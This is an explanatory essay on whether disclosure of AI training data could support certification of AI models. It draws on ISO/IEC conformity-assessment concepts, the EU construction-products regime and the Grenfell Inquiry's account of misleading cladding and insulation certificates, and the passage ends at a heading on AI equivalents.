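# What training-data disclosure would make AI models certifiable

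## What does it take to certify something, and what could be certified about an AI model?

Certification is a written statement, by a body independent of the maker, that a thing meets stated requirements. Certificates exist for fire doors, electrical appliances, welding processes and the management of whole companies, and a family of international standards governs who may issue them and on what evidence. AI models are a recent candidate for certification. A large language model, which answers questions and writes text or code, gets its abilities from training on an enormous collection of text and then from several further rounds of training. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many systems) to disclose some facts about both the text and the training. Whether such facts could support a certificate depends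 partly on what certifiers need and partly on what the certificate would state about the model.

### Declarations, checks and certificates

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC set out the common vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). The standard defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The "object" that must meet the requirements can be a product, process, service, organisation, data or a claim. A training dataset could therefore be assessed in its own right, and so could a single statement about how a developer trained a model.

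The name of the result depends on who does the assessment. When a manufacturer checks its own goods and states that they conform, it issues a declaration. A customer may also check, for example by sending an inspector to a supplier's plant, but ISO/IEC have no special word for a customer's statement. Certification requires a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object being assessed. If an outside consultant works on the maker's behalf and under its control, the assessment still counts as the maker's own. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in a presentation that the third party still has a financial interest in the assessment itself.

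*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018), a NIST primer by Carnahan and Phelps, associates declarations with products whose failure would do little harm, or with markets where penalties and recalls work. *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards and accreditation institute, adds new and complex products that the maker understands better than any outside body, provided that an accredited in-house department, separate from design and sales, carries out the assessment. AI policy leans heavily towards self-assessment. Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count towards both figures because they offer a choice.

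Whoever does the work, the evidence comes mostly from testing, inspection and auditing. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, as when a laboratory heats a panel and records when it ignites. Inspection may rest on professional judgement, as when a building inspector examines a staircase and decides whether it meets the code. An auditor gathers records and other information and compares them with requirements fixed beforehand, which suits objects that can't be physically tested, such as a company's procedures. A certifier issues a certificate only after reviewing the evidence and deciding that it is good enough.

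Certificates also differ in what they cover. Product certification covers the goods. Process certification covers a way of doing something, such as welding, though the assessor may also test sample welds. Management-system certification covers how an organisation sets objectives, assigns responsibilities and corrects its mistakes. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing certification schemes, gives an example in which a third party certifies a firm's environmental management system, but only the firm itself declares that its product meets the rules on recycled material. A customer can't learn from the certificate whether the product meets those rules. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, could be misread in the same way. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the standard is not a technical specification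 for individual AI systems.

Certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation, in which a third party formally states that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. In the EU, each member state appoints one accreditation body, and these bodies evaluate one another. EU product laws also provide for notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments under a given law.

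### What every certificate needs

NIST reduces certification to four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and will it continue to? Answering these questions requires agreement on what is being certified, which can be surprisingly hard to settle for AI models.

A certificate has to identify exactly what it certifies. A product name is not enough to identify a model, because developers often keep several versions under similar names and can replace the files behind a name. Researchers can be more precise by giving a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anything in the file changes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives a snapshot hash for every openly available model in its experiments. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, shows why this matters. According to its official description, the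 version its developers chose at the end of mid-training, one stage of its training, came from the third of several data orderings they had tried. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the hash of the repository's main model does not match that of the last version from the third ordering, and that this divergence may contribute to differences in performance at the start of the next stage. A certificate for "OLMo 2 1B after mid-training" would therefore have been ambiguous, even though the developers had published nearly everything.

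Certification also needs a stated requirement. The ISO/IEC draft recommends stating requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances, in wording that different assessors will apply in the same way. A requirement can specify either performance or design. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of water pipes, a performance standard sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material, while a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter. They also warn against requirements that leave out what matters, such as an electrical-safety standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but not the heating element. For AI models, there is often no limiting value to apply. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body consider the general framework of certification adequate for AI, but they find that it lacks agreed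 measures, for example of how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or of the threshold at which a model counts as "robust".

Certification also requires evidence. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that developers assemble a portfolio that backs each claim with a test report or process record, in a common format that an assessor can follow without the developer's help. This evidence is always narrower than the certificate it supports. According to the ISO/IEC draft, test results apply only to the items tested, whereas the certificate can cover the whole object, including untested items.

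Certification schemes differ mainly in how they justify that step. In the simplest, the certifier tests samples and certifies the product type, meaning the defined product that the samples represent. The certifier's statement does not cover units that leave the factory later, although the manufacturer may itself declare that they conform. In more demanding schemes, the certifier also carries out surveillance, which means periodically taking new samples from the factory or the market and assessing the production process or auditing the management system. Construction-product rules rely partly on the manufacturer's own continuous checks, known as factory production control.

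Each new plasterboard might differ from the last, but a hash can prove that a copy of a model's files is exact. The risk with AI models is that a developer retrains or adjusts one and keeps selling it under the old name. The rules that a scheme can contain under the ISO/IEC draft include how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. EU law already has such a rule for high-risk AI systems, which need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to a guide from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025). If a developer updates a model every few weeks, how often it needs a new assessment depends on what counts as "substantial".

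Assessors of software have shifted their attention from the finished product to how it is made. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC give an example from medical devices in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), their technical report on assessing AI. Under the EU's former medical-device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their entire quality system for assessment, because nobody can test software exhaustively and checks on the product gave too little assurance. The newer regulations no longer require this, but CEN and CENELEC say they know of no maker of a software device that has chosen another route.

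### How developers make a large model

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. To produce text, a computer converts the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and obtains a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the model's predictions come closer to the training text. Engineers do not choose the individual weights, and looking at them does not directly reveal which documents shaped them.

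The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient worked example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions ("checkpoints") as well as the final weights. The larger models have 32 billion weights.

The team first gathered web pages, scientific PDFs and other sources, converted them to plain text, removed duplicates, and cleaned and filtered the result, which left a pool of 9 trillion tokens. From this pool they drew a data mix of about 6 trillion tokens, deciding how much each source should contribute and which material to repeat.

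Pretraining is the first large pass over that text. For the 32-billion-weight model, it covered about 5.5 trillion tokens and took about six weeks, mostly on 1,024 specialised processors. In the next stage, called "midtraining", the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. They did this in two parallel runs and merged the results. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, which taught it to handle long documents.

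A model at this point can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a usable one. For Olmo 3, this meant fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Represented but misread* (2026) records that the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put reinforcement learning before the training on pairs. Post-training took the Olmo team only about 9 of the 56 days, during which they ran each stage several times with different settings. Although this phase is short compared with pretraining, improvements in ability increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which is an expert review of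 the evidence on AI risks.

Finally, the developer releases the model, either by publishing the weights or by letting customers use it through a website or programming interface, and soon updates it. The Olmo team used one base model to make a "Think" model that writes out long chains of reasoning, an "Instruct" model that answers briefly, and a set of research models trained by reinforcement learning alone. It then released Olmo 3.1, which included a Think model that had gone through more reinforcement learning. All the variants of a given size share their pretraining data, so a certificate for that data could cover them all. A certificate for how one variant answers questions would not apply to the others.

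### Three kinds of claim

A certificate for an AI model might cover the data used to train it, what its developer did, or how the model behaves. A data claim would be "the developer used no unlicensed books". A process claim would be "the developer applied the filter before training". A behaviour claim would be "the model refuses requests of this kind". An assessor would need different evidence to check each kind of claim.

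To certify that no unlicensed books were used, the assessor needs the dataset and the licences. A random sample is weak evidence that trillions of tokens include no unlicensed books. Suppose an assessor draws 10,000 tokens at random from a 6-trillion-token mix, traces each one to its source and finds no unlicensed book. At 95% confidence, this shows that such books make up less than about 0.03% of the mix, which could still be 1.8 billion tokens, or 18,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Searching the whole mix against a catalogue of titles is more effective for the books in that catalogue. The assessor also needs a definition of "used", because a book can be in the developer's pool and never reach the mix. The definition should also cover books that a model learned from before generating synthetic training examples, since some of Olmo 3's post-training examples are synthetic.

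The filter claim concerns whether and when the developer ran the filter, and even the complete dataset proves little about that. A developer who trained on unfiltered text and later filtered the copy meant for the assessor could present exactly the same files as an honest one. The assessor needs a training record with dated logs, the filter's code, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and some reason to believe that nobody created the record afterwards. The books claim also depends on such a record, because a clean dataset is irrelevant unless something ties it to these particular weights.

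An assessor could in principle check refusals without any training documents, but would need access to the model, a definition of "requests of this kind", a test procedure and a pass mark. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Verification applies to "The model refused 990 of 1,000 test requests in March" and to the claims about books and filters. "The model will refuse such requests from the public" needs validation, so the assessor can use the test results to confirm only that this claim is plausible.

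A claim about a model's behaviour also has to specify whether it covers the weights or the whole product. An update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. A separate filter in front of the model may block a request that the model would have answered, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that filter.

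One claim about a model can be true while another is false. A developer can run its filter on schedule and still release a model that answers dangerous questions, because the filter missed some dangerous material or later training reintroduced it. A model that refuses every such question may still have been trained on pirated novels. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction by rating process and outcomes separately. A team can score well on process for having considered whether its performance measures fit its fairness goals, and badly on outcomes because they do not fit. Whether a model is certifiable therefore depends on what it would be certified for.

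In some industries, a claim about what a product is made of can stand in for a claim about how it performs. A design standard for copper pipes works because engineers know how copper of a given gauge behaves under pressure. Whether anyone understands training data well enough to predict a model's behavior from it is an empirical question. Kuch and Kirmes are cautious about complex models in general, and think assessors can evaluate deep neural networks only indirectly, through management systems and monitoring in use. That may be the best option for now, but the resulting certificate describes how a company works, so a buyer who wanted to know what the model refuses would have to find out some other way.

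## How are building materials certified, and what must the maker disclose?

European law lets makers of building materials support a claim about a product's performance by having the product tested or, in some cases, by inferring its performance from its contents. The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3110* (2024), which began replacing a 2011 regulation in January 2026. Its duties take effect for one group of products at a time, normally a year after the European Commission makes a technical standard for that group mandatory. Until then, makers follow the older rules, which work in much the same way.

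National governments decide how safe a building must be, while the EU regulation sets how makers measure and report their products' performance. A carpet in a poor fire class can be legal to sell, and the architect has to check whether that class is good enough for a hotel corridor.

### From product type to declaration

The maker first defines the product type, which the European Union calls "the abstract model of individual products". The intended use and a set of characteristics determine the type, and products of one type can't differ in performance. A board that comes in three colours can be a single type if colour doesn't affect how it performs. If the maker changes the binder and the board burns differently, the new board is a different type. Identical boards from two makers are still two types, because each maker is responsible for its own. A product type allows any variation that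 leaves performance unchanged, unlike a hash, which identifies an AI model by its exact files. This works only because the law also specifies which aspects of performance count.

A building product's essential characteristics are the aspects that relate to what buildings need, such as structural strength, fire safety, clean indoor air, sound insulation and energy efficiency, and they include environmental effects over the product's life. A technical standard for each group of products lists the relevant characteristics and prescribes how to assess them. The result is either a number or a class, which is a range of numbers. The European Commission can also set minimum levels, and separate requirements that a product must meet before anyone may sell it.

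The maker then signs a declaration of performance and conformity. The declaration identifies the product type, its declared uses, the standard applied and any notified body involved, and gives the product's performance for each characteristic. The maker must write these values in the declaration itself and can't just point to another document. If the maker declares no performance for a characteristic, it must write "NULL", so a buyer can see the gap. The maker takes legal responsibility for the declaration by drawing it up. National authorities must presume the declaration is accurate unless they have objective signs that it isn't.

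A technical file contains the evidence for the declaration. A declaration can also become outdated. FPS Economy, Belgium's economy ministry, warns that makers may have to reassess and retest existing products when a new standard arrives.

### Six systems of control

An outsider does more or less of this work depending on which of six "assessment and verification systems" applies. In every system, the maker runs its own factory production control.

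| System | What else the maker does | What the notified body does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+ | Tests samples at the plant; writes the technical file | Assesses performance; inspects the plant before certifying and periodically afterwards; tests audit samples before sale | Reinforcing steel |
| 1 | Same as 1+ | Same as 1+, without audit samples | Glued laminated timber |
| 2+ | Assesses performance; tests samples at the plant; writes the technical file | Reviews the maker's assessment; inspects the plant before certifying its production control and periodically afterwards | Solid structural timber |
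| 3+ | Calculates environmental performance | Checks the data, assumptions, method and use of software; visits the plant to check company-specific data | Environmental figures for all products |
| 3 | Chooses samples; writes the technical file | Assesses performance, for instance from a notified laboratory's tests; confirms the product type | Thermal insulation |
| 4 | Assesses performance; writes the technical file | Nothing | Sinks |

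Assessing performance often means type testing, in which a laboratory tests representative samples of the product type. Even under system 1+, the notified body may instead rely on calculation, tabulated values or documents that describe the product. The European Union instructs standards bodies to offer methods less burdensome than testing where these are appropriate and do not make the results less accurate or reliable.

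Systems 2+ and 3 differ in kind, although their numbering suggests levels on a single scale. Under 2+, a notified body inspects the factory and certifies its production control, while the maker measures the product's performance. Under 3, an independent laboratory measures performance, but nobody from outside has to visit the factory. A buyer might therefore wonder under 2+ whether the maker measured correctly, and under 3 whether later boards perform like the one tested.

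The law also bars notified bodies from having business ties with the makers of products they assess and from selling consultancy in the product families they cover. The pay of their managers and assessors may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. A body that belongs to a trade association can qualify if it demonstrates its independence. These rules do not remove the financial interest that NIST pointed out, since a certifier still earns more with more clients.

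When the Commission assigns a system, it must consider the product's intended use, the damage a defect could do, how sensitive performance is to variations in production, how likely manufacturing errors are and how easy they are to detect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1310* (2026) contains the resulting table. Bricks and other masonry units get system 2+, which requires outside control, if engineers design the structure with low safety factors. They get system 4, which does not, if the safety factors are high or the wall carries no load.

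Each system applies to a characteristic of a product, so one product can fall under several. For an insulation board, system 3 covers how well it insulates, 3+ covers its environmental figures and 2+ covers the dangerous substances it contains. Its fire class may need another system. If the board reaches class A, B or C because of an identifiable production stage that improves its fire performance, such as adding a flame retardant, system 1 applies. Without such a stage, system 3 is enough. The stricter requirement makes sense because a factory could botch or skip the stage and the boards would look the same. Much of a language model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests likewise comes from post-training, so the same reasoning would favour outside checks on that stage in particular.

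For cement characteristics related to its constituents, the European Commission requires system 2+, in which a notified body certifies the factory's production control. For all other characteristics, it requires system 1+, which adds audit samples and an independent assessment of performance. For dangerous substances, 2+ covers their content, while their emission into indoor air falls under system 3, which requires an independent assessment of the product. The split between content and performance isn't fully consistent, since 2+ also covers the release of dangerous substances into soil and groundwater. Still, regulators evidently think that claims about ingredients and claims about performance need different evidence, even for the same product.

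### Following a steel bar

Builders cast ribbed steel bars into concrete to carry the tension that concrete can't. Once the concrete sets, nobody can see a weak bar. Suppose a mill wants to sell a new bar under system 1+.

The mill defines the type, such as a bar of a certain strength grade in a range of diameters, and the notified body checks that the definition is correct. The body then selects bars to represent the type and tests them, for example by pulling them until they stretch and break. The body may use the mill's own laboratory if there is a good reason, such as the nature of the test equipment, but it must first check the calibration of the machines and the quality of the results, and it takes full responsibility for the tests.

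Even with good test results, the mill gets a certificate only after the notified body has inspected the plant, including every location where a significant part of the manufacturing takes place. The mill must show which control measures it uses, how often it applies them and which parameters are critical to performance. If the mill can't keep performance constant, the European Union requires the body to demand corrections and withhold the certificate. Once the body is satisfied, it issues a "certificate of constancy of performance and of conformity". The mill then signs its declaration and puts the CE mark, followed by the notified body's number, on the bars or their label.

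From then on, factory production control has to run from the arrival of raw materials to the dispatch of finished bars. At a steel mill this could mean analysing the chemistry of each melt, recording temperatures during rolling and cutting test pieces from the finished bars. The mill has to follow a prescribed test plan, and the product's technical standard sets the minimum number of samples. The notified body returns periodically to inspect the plant and also tests audit samples before the bars go on sale.

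If the bars no longer perform like the certified type, the notified body must require corrective measures and, if necessary, suspend or withdraw the certificate. It must also inform other notified bodies that do similar work for the same kind of product, which makes it harder for a mill that loses its certificate to take the same bar to a more lenient certifier.

Audit samples alone couldn't support this certificate. If 60 randomly chosen bars all pass a pass/fail test, up to about 5% of the mill's output could still be defective, at 95% confidence. Measuring each bar's strength gives more information, because it shows how far the bars are above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 500 megapascals, a unit of stress, and the 60 bars average 560 with a standard deviation of 12. The minimum is then five standard deviations below the average. If the strengths follow a bell curve, far fewer than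 one bar in a thousand will be too weak.

The bell curve is an assumption about the untested bars, and factory production control makes it reasonable. A melt with the wrong chemistry could produce a whole batch of weak bars, which tests on the earlier 60 would not have revealed. The mill's records give the certifier reason to think the untested bars came from the same process as the tested ones.

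The insulation board, by contrast, falls under system 3. The maker takes the samples, a notified laboratory tests them, and the notified body assesses the result and confirms the product type. The maker must control its production, but the system includes no outside inspection of that control. If the maker sends in an unusually good board, or later changes the recipe, a correct laboratory report can still mislead buyers. Differences between tested and sold products were among the problems with the insulation on Grenfell Tower, the London block that burned in 2017.

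### When composition alone is enough

Fire-testing every new type of brick would waste money. Under European Union law, the Commission may set conditions for makers to declare a product's performance class without a test, where the nature of the product makes it clear that testing would be "unnecessary or redundant". A system of this kind has existed for fire performance since the 1990s.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision 96/603/EC* (1996), as later amended, places products made only from certain materials in class A1, for products that do not contribute to a fire. The list includes concrete, steel, glass, bricks, natural stone, gypsum and mineral wool. Any organic content must be evenly distributed and make up no more than 1.0% of each material by weight or volume, whichever is stricter. A maker can glue listed materials together if the glue is no more than 0.1% of the product.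 It can also add an inorganic coating, as on coated metal.

The decision excludes panels with an organic layer and any other product whose organic material, apart from glue, is unevenly distributed, because the arrangement of that material affects how the product burns. For example, two mineral panels could each be 100 mm thick and contain 1% plastic by volume. In one, the plastic is a binder spread evenly through the panel. In the other, it is a 1 mm sheet on the face, where flames can spread across it. Both panels would have the same ingredient list, including the percentages. The EU's disclosure forms for AI models also cover ingredients, so it matters whether the arrangement of training data can make a similar difference.

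Even for a pure material, the name may not be enough. Steel, copper, zinc, aluminium and lead qualify only when they are "not in finely divided form". Fine iron powder, for example, can burn, although a steel beam doesn't.

Makers can also skip the fire test for some wood products, even though wood burns. The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2005/610/EC* (2005) puts glued laminated timber in class D-s2, d0 if it meets its European product standard, has a mean density of at least 380 kg per cubic metre and is at least 40 mm thick. That is a middling fire class with moderate smoke and no burning droplets. The rule applies to every wood species and glue that the product standard covers. The Commission waived testing because the fire performance of these products was well established and national fire regulators knew it well enough not to need tests.

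Some entries in the same decision set more detailed conditions. Carpets qualify according to their surface fibre, pile thickness and total mass, and only when laid on a specified kind of base. A polypropylene carpet can have a foam backing only if the foam is one type of synthetic rubber and the carpet is heavy enough. Such details suggest that regulators knew the limits of their knowledge and kept the entries within them.

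These shortcuts are sound because very few variables affect the outcome. For glued timber, two numbers and conformity with a product standard are enough. The material is also uniform enough for an average to be meaningful, so 1% organic content in a whole load of concrete means roughly 1% in each block. Most importantly, people had already burned many similar products under controlled conditions, so they knew how composition relates to fire performance. Without those earlier tests, they could not skip the test for a new beam, because they could not predict its fire performance from a density of 380 kg per cubic metre.

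Each inference about a material covers only one property. A maker of glued timber can declare its fire class from its density and thickness, but other characteristics in structural use, such as strength, fall under system 1, which requires independent assessment and factory inspections. Density and thickness evidently don't establish whether the glue will hold. Likewise, successfully predicting one property of an AI model from its training data would not justify inferring its other properties.

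A product that misses the conditions, such as timber 35 mm thick, might still reach the same fire class, but its maker has to show this through the ordinary tests. The thresholds can therefore be cautious, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than a wrong exemption.

Which products should be classified without testing is still disputed. The 1996 list does not apply under the new regulation. Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU law, carries text from a draft replacement, which describes the listed products as having "stable and predictable" fire performance. EuroWindoor, the association of European window and door makers, objects in *Classification without testing of reaction to fire class A1* (2026) to how the draft carries over the 1.0% limit for flat glass. It singles out laminated glass, which has an organic layer between the panes. By a rough calculation, a 0.38 mm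 plastic film between two 4 mm panes makes up about 4.5% of the product's volume and 2% of its weight, both above the limit. Yet the 1996 list names laminated glass among the types of glass it includes. EuroWindoor wants a different threshold for such products. Test results on how laminated glass behaves in a fire are needed to settle whether that is safe.

A maker that classifies its product without testing also needs no outside assessor. To reduce the burden on makers, the European Commission assigns system 4 whenever a maker uses one of these exemptions, whatever system would otherwise apply. The maker alone determines that its mineral wool contains less than 1.0% organic material, and an error in that figure could make the A1 class wrong. The maker explains in its technical file why the exemption applies.

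Authorities can at least check such a figure against the product. A laboratory can weigh a piece of mineral wool, burn off the binder and weigh it again. An AI model's weights allow no comparably simple check of what the model was trained on. A certifier who relied on the composition of training data would therefore need the training record, even if we understood how data affects behaviour as well as we understand how binder affects the way mineral wool burns.

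### Who sees the evidence

Buyers see the declared performance, instructions for use, safety information and a general description that includes the main materials. Makers must also pass on the information that EU chemicals law requires about hazardous substances. They don't have to give buyers the full recipe or their machine settings. A builder doesn't need the temperature of the rolling mill to know how much load a steel bar can take, as long as somebody competent has tested the bar and inspected the mill.

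The notified body sees much more, and its staff must keep what they learn secret from everyone except the authorities. The European Union also gives makers the right to ask suppliers to give the notified body whatever access to their documents and premises it needs for its work. An AI developer that buys datasets or synthetic examples from other companies would need a similar right for a certifier to check where that data came from.

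If no standard covers a product, its maker can apply to a technical assessment body. The two sign an agreement on commercial secrecy, unless the maker decides otherwise. The maker then hands over a technical file describing the product, its use and the planned factory production control. The body works with other assessment bodies to develop a method for assessing the product, and publishes it. Competitors can therefore read how assessors measure performance without seeing the technical file.

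The maker must keep the documents behind a declaration for 10 years after supplying the product, and must produce them within 10 days if a national authority demands them. The regulation also introduces a digital product passport, a set of electronic records that people can open through a code on the product. The passport must contain both the declaration and the technical file, with different levels of access. The Commission decides who may see which parts, and must take into account trade secrets, intellectual property and the safety of buildings.

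## How did certification fail for the cladding and insulation examined by the Grenfell Inquiry?

The Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017 killed 72 people. The flames spread quickly mainly because a recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a plastic core. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, describes how manufacturers obtained certificates for the panels and the insulation behind them. Most of the certificates came from the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier. Its scheme was separate from the EU system described above, but British architects and building inspectors relied on it.

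### A panel that burned differently when folded

The panel, Reynobond 55 PE, was a 3 mm sheet of polyethylene between two 0.5 mm sheets of aluminium. Arconic made it in France and sold it flat. Other companies cut it to size and either riveted it to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, folded it into shallow trays called cassettes, which hung on hidden rails.

In December 2004 the French building-research centre CSTB tested the riveted and cassette forms of the panel for Arconic. The riveted form appeared to reach class B, the third of seven European fire classes (Test 5A). The laboratory stopped the cassette test (Test 5B) after 850 seconds because heat release had passed 400 kilowatts, and the cassette form received no class.

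The riveted and cassette panels had the same ingredients. But to fold a panel into a cassette, a fabricator must cut grooves in the aluminium, which exposes more of the core. The folds can also trap molten polyethylene, and the aluminium deforms more easily without rivets to hold it in place. Arconic had expected cassettes to do better because they have fewer exposed edges. That was plausible but wrong, and no one could have found the error from a list of ingredients.

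Arconic dismissed Test 5B as a rogue result. The test used only one specimen, so the result could have been a rogue, but Arconic could easily have checked. The European method requires at least three specimens, and in borderline cases the laboratory may test two more and discard the highest and lowest results. Arconic did not test the cassette again until 2011, when CSTB again had to stop the test early. In the meantime, Arconic advertised class B for both forms.

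Even the class B result was doubtful. In 2016 Claude Wehrle, a senior member of Arconic's technical team, wrote to colleagues that the company had achieved it by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish what he meant, but noted that Test 5A left an air gap of at least 50 mm behind the panel, while later tests used a more realistic 20 mm. In 2013 the riveted panel reached only class C.

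### A certificate without the failed test

Arconic needed the Board's certificate to sell panels for British housing. On its application form, the Board asked for all test data from the previous three years, which included Test 5B, and the contract required Arconic to disclose any data it had. Wehrle sent only Test 5A, which he called "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE".

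At Arconic's suggestion, the Board had agreed to certify the panel as it left the factory, without regard to how builders would fix it. But a laboratory can't run the European test on an unfixed panel. CSTB had also written in its report on Test 5A that class B applied only to riveted panels. The certificate, issued in January 2008, showed both forms of the panel without distinguishing between them. It also stated that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", Class 0 being the British fire class that designers looked for. The only British fire test results Arconic had given the Board for the panel were for a version with a fire-retardant core.

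The Board considered that the certificate covered only three finishes, because colour can affect how a panel burns. Arconic used the certificate to sell panels in any colour, including those chosen for Grenfell Tower.

The Board reviewed its certificates at least every three years, and on 24 June 2011 it confirmed that this one was still valid. Five days later, CSTB told Arconic that it had stopped another cassette test early. Arconic did not tell the Board, although its contract required it to report new information immediately.

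The next review began in October 2013. By January 2015 the Board had written to Arconic at least twelve times without getting the information it wanted. During those months Arconic put all its polyethylene-core panels in class E and told its sales staff to stop claiming class B. CSTB later moved the riveted form back up to class C. In April 2014 an Arconic saleswoman still sent the old certificate to the company that was to install the cladding at Grenfell. The Board could have suspended the certificate because Arconic failed to respond, but it completed the review from brochures, datasheets and other public information.

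The Board's staff saw no need for new test reports because they believed that a product's fire class would not change as long as the product and the manufacturing process stayed the same. Factory production control relies on similar reasoning, which works only if the original test was sound. The European classification reports also expired after five years. And the Board had little basis for judging whether the product had stayed the same, because in seven years it had received two reports on production and had never agreed a quality plan to compare them with.

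About seven weeks after the fire, the Board reissued the certificate and again gave the polyethylene-core panel class B. It learned of Test 5B only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the Inquiry.

### A new foam with an old test

Kingspan's K15 made up only about 5% of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, but its apparent success led a competitor, Celotex, to market the product that made up most of the rest. Official guidance for England called for insulation of "limited combustibility" on buildings over 18 metres tall. K15 could never meet that standard because it is a foil-faced board of phenolic foam, a plastic that burns. The alternative was to pass a large fire test on a complete wall system, and a pass applied only to the combination of materials tested.

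In May 2005 a wall containing K15 met the criteria. Kingspan chose outer boards that nobody would use on a real building, because it wanted them to represent any cladding that doesn't burn. The next year Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and the gases that expand it, and perforated the foil. The foil's manufacturer had warned that gases from the burning foam could escape through the holes and catch fire. Kingspan's technical director thought the holes insignificant because they took up less than 0.5% of the surface. In small-scale tests reported in 2008, the new board ignited sooner than the old one and gave off twice as much heat.

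Four walls with the new board failed the large test in 2007 and 2008. A Kingspan project leader described the first as a "raging inferno". The company kept selling the new board on the basis of the 2005 test.

The Board of Agrément issued its first K15 certificate in October 2008. The Board described the 2005 test in it without giving the date. It did not know that Kingspan no longer made the version tested, or that the four later tests had failed. It also stated that K15 was Class 0, using text from a Kingspan brochure without supporting test data. It directed readers who wanted to use K15 on buildings over 18 metres to seek advice from Kingspan, the certificate holder.

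Other bodies then relied on this certificate. In 2009 LABC, the association of local-authority building inspectors, certified that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility". David Jones, the Herefordshire inspector who wrote this, had no training in fire testing, and his county had no buildings over 18 metres. He worked from the Board's certificate and a Kingspan brochure. He said LABC had told him that he need not verify the certificate's contents. LABC disputed this, but the Inquiry believed him. NHBC, the largest private building-control body, accepted K15 on tall buildings because of the Board's certificate and letters from Kingspan. Nobody had checked the original claim, but a designer could have taken these approvals for independent confirmation of it.

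In this case, knowing the ingredients would have been enough to reject the claim, because a plastic foam can't be a material of limited combustibility. Knowing the ingredients is sometimes enough to disprove a claim about performance even when it isn't enough to predict performance, as with the folded panel.

In July 2014 Kingspan finally passed another large wall test, using a trial version of K15 that it never sold. The project leader had taken steps to have labels reading "trial" removed from the boards, and the laboratory's reports called them simply K15. Kingspan used the result to sell the standard board and didn't withdraw the result until October 2020.

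### The Inquiry's findings and the companies' replies

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic and Kingspan had deliberately misled the certifiers. It also found serious incompetence at the Board and LABC in the K15 case, and thought both had compromised their independence by negotiating the wording of certificates with Kingspan. The Board had done the same with Arconic. Wehrle reviewed the draft Reynobond certificate at least three times, and the Board accepted his wording each time.

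UKAS, the national accreditation body, should have noticed such weaknesses. Its policy was to assess each of the Board's certification schemes at least once every four years, but it assessed the one for walls and cladding only once between 2008 and 2016. In the four years to 2016 it watched only one of the large wall tests that the BRE laboratory carried out. When UKAS examined the Reynobond certificate after the fire, its assessors reported that suitable test data supported it, without noticing that the data covered only riveted panels. Their leader had worked for the Board until 2012. UKAS accepted that its systems needed improvement and told the Inquiry that it had changed its procedures.

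Arconic argued that the certificate recorded what the panels could achieve, and that designers had to decide whether they suited a particular building. The Inquiry agreed that this was the designers' responsibility, but designers could not meet it without the results that Arconic had withheld. In *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*, the journalist Peter Apps also reports Arconic's position that the panels had been "misused" at Grenfell and that it was entitled to expect UK regulation to make their use safe.

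Kingspan's managers said they had thought the old and new foams were very similar, and that other parts of the walls might have caused the failures. The second point is fair, since the tests measured whole walls. For the same reason, the 2005 pass did not show that K15 was safe in other walls, although Kingspan had used it as evidence that it was. According to Apps, Kingspan has emphasised that the new board has passed several tests since the fire. Those results may support using the board in the walls tested, but Kingspan did not have them when it made its earlier claims.

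Wehrle refused to give evidence in person, so the Inquiry relied on his written statement and emails. Arconic's president testified and accepted that the company had concealed how badly cassettes performed. The Inquiry had no power to decide criminal liability. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that prosecutors will decide on charges before 14 June 2027. They were still reviewing the evidence in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Build £2M Replica of Grenfell Tower* (2026).

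### Four disclosure failures and their AI equivalents

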